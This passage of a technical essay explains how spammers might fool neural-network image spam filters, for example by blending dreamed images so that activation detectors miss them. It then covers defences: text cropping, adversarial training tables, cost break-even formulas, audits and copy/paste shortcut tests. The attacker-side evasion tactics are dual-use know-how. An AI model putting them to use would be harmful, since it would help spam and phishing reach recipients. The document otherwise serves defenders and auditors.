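A detector could instead look for unusual activations, because visualisations usually activate neurons much more strongly than photographs do. Blending can bring the activations back into the normal range. Suppose no photograph raises a certain neuron above 10, one dreamed picture raises it to 14, and the other three pictures in an equal blend raise it to only 2 each. If the neuron just adds up weighted pixels, the blend gives (14 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 5, which is within the normal range. Real neurons aren't this simple, but an attacker doesn't need extreme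 activations, only a final score that passes the filter's threshold.

Both kinds of detector work best if the attacker doesn't have a copy. An attacker who has a copy could add a penalty to the ascent for images that the detector flags, much as Casper and colleagues' disguise loss penalises patches that look generated.

### Checking what the attacker has to keep

A spammer can change the background freely but has to leave the message readable. Yuan and colleagues used this constraint to find advertisements. Their tool, Malèna, first looks for text or a QR code, because an advertisement needs contact details. It then finds the people in the picture and classifies those regions separately, which excludes much of the added noise. Of the images it flagged, 91% were correct (precision), and it found 85% of those it should have flagged (recall).

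A spam filter could similarly crop out the text and classify it separately from the background, which would reduce the influence of a dreamed blend. Ji and colleagues recommend combining text recognition with visual analysis in phishing detectors. Distorted letters can defeat text recognition, as they did in the SpamAssassin tests. But to evade both checks, the spammer would have to distort the letters enough to prevent text recognition and add enough harmless features to mislead the image classifier, while keeping the message readable to people.

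A multimodal language model, which processes text and pictures together, could do both jobs. In *From ML to LLM* (2024), a phishing detector based on such a model resisted adversarial webpages better than older detectors, though some pages still got past it. Many of the pages deceived people in a user study, so human review isn't a complete safeguard either.

### What adversarial training changes

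Adversarial training makes small changes to an image less effective at fooling a classifier. Crawford and colleagues attacked an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one on CIFAR-10. The table gives the percentage of images each network still labelled correctly.

| Largest change per pixel value (grey levels) | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.1 | 87.8 |
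| 3 | 3.7 | 83.2 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 61.6 |
| 16 | 0.7 | 14.2 |

At 32 levels, the adversarially trained network got only 1.4% right. The training evidently means an attacker needs a larger change, but it doesn't make the network immune. Crawford and colleagues estimated that the average limit needed to alter the predictive features in an image was about 3 grey levels for the ordinary network and 13 for the adversarially trained one.

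Phung and Stamp's combined attack typically changes an image by 14 to 28 levels, which is around the size of change that makes this robust network fail. The comparison is rough, because the CIFAR-10 attack had full access to the network and used all of its permitted change solely to fool it.

At 32 levels, nearly all the successful attacks on the robust network altered features that separately trained networks also use. People can often recognise such features, since the gradients of robust networks tend to point towards things that look like the target class. This makes an attack harder to disguise when the target is a visible object such as a toaster, because people will see the toaster if only something that looks like one can raise the "toaster" score.

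For a spam filter, the same effect could help the attacker. When the features of "non-spam" are mostly those of photographs, a robust filter forces the attacker to add something more like a real photograph. The recipient will notice the picture behind the text but has little reason to suspect it. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes to an image, but not that an advertisement with a beach in the background is still spam.

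### Whether the protection is worth its cost

The robust network in the table also made more mistakes on unaltered images. Raff and colleagues give a simple formula for when this is acceptable. Let A be the ordinary network's accuracy, z the accuracy lost through robust training, and p the share of all inputs that are attacks. If every error costs the same, robust training breaks even when

z = A · p

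The formula assumes that every attack fools the ordinary network and that attacks cause no extra errors in the robust one. With the figures above, A is 0.941 and z is 0.063, so attacks would have to make up about 6.7% of all images. If a successful attack did ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the required share would fall to about 0.7%. A missed spam image usually wastes a few seconds of the recipient's time, while a wrongly blocked invoice can be expensive, so robust training seems not to be worthwhile for most spam filters. Raff and colleagues add that robust training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, though this matters less for networks as small as those Phung and Stamp attacked.

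Cheaper recommended measures include regular retraining and random audits. Retraining changes the filter, so a pattern made for the old version may stop working. This should help most against adversarial bugs, which depend on one set of weights. A dreamed blend that contains predictive features may keep working, because the retrained filter is likely to learn those features again.

In an audit, people check a random sample of the filter's decisions. This is useful even if nobody knows what an attack would look like, and it gives an estimate of p, the share of images that are attacks. If reviewers who could recognise every attack checked 1,000 random images and found none, they could say with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.3%.

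### Finding a shortcut before an attacker does

The operator can also run DeepDream, with the advantage of full access to the filter. Raising the filter's "harmless" score from many different starting pictures may repeatedly produce the same pattern, such as a coloured border that happened to be common in the harmless training images. Such a pattern may be a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with whether an image is spam.

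Casper and colleagues developed the copy/paste attack, a way to check such suspicions with ordinary pictures. To find out what could make a ResNet-50 mistake a bee for a fly, they first generated adversarial patches without the terms that disguise a patch, and noticed coloured circles in them. A traffic light also has coloured circles, so they pasted a photograph of one into a picture of a bee. The network had classified the original picture as a bee with 55% confidence, and it classified the new one as a fly with 97% confidence.

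This confirms that the network's association between coloured circles and flies can cause an error, but it doesn't measure how often that happens. For each test, Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural pictures as patches and showed the six most successful results out of 50 source images. An operator would need the success rate over all the images.

The operator would also need a control. Suppose pasting a strip of blue sky into 1,000 spam images makes the filter accept 300 of them. If a plain grey strip of the same size in the same position makes it accept 280, most of the effect comes from covering part of the advertisement. If the grey strip makes it accept only 20, the filter has probably learned to associate sky with harmless images. The operator could then add spam images with sky to the training set, retrain the filter and repeat the test.

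DeepDream may not be the best way to find candidates for these tests. When Casper and colleagues looked for something that would make a network classify an Indian elephant as an African one, ordinary feature visualisation did not help. The two classes share many features, so a visualisation of the African elephant class mostly shows what both have in common. They got better results by optimising patches on pictures of Indian elephants. The MD dataset has the same problem, since spam and harmless images both contain photographs. An operator would probably learn more by optimising a patch on spam images until the filter accepts them.

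Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network rather than to confirm a theory about it. A model's owner can also manipulate its visualisations, so an outside auditor can't accept them as proof on their own. The auditor should also run the paste test, because it records how the filter labels real images.
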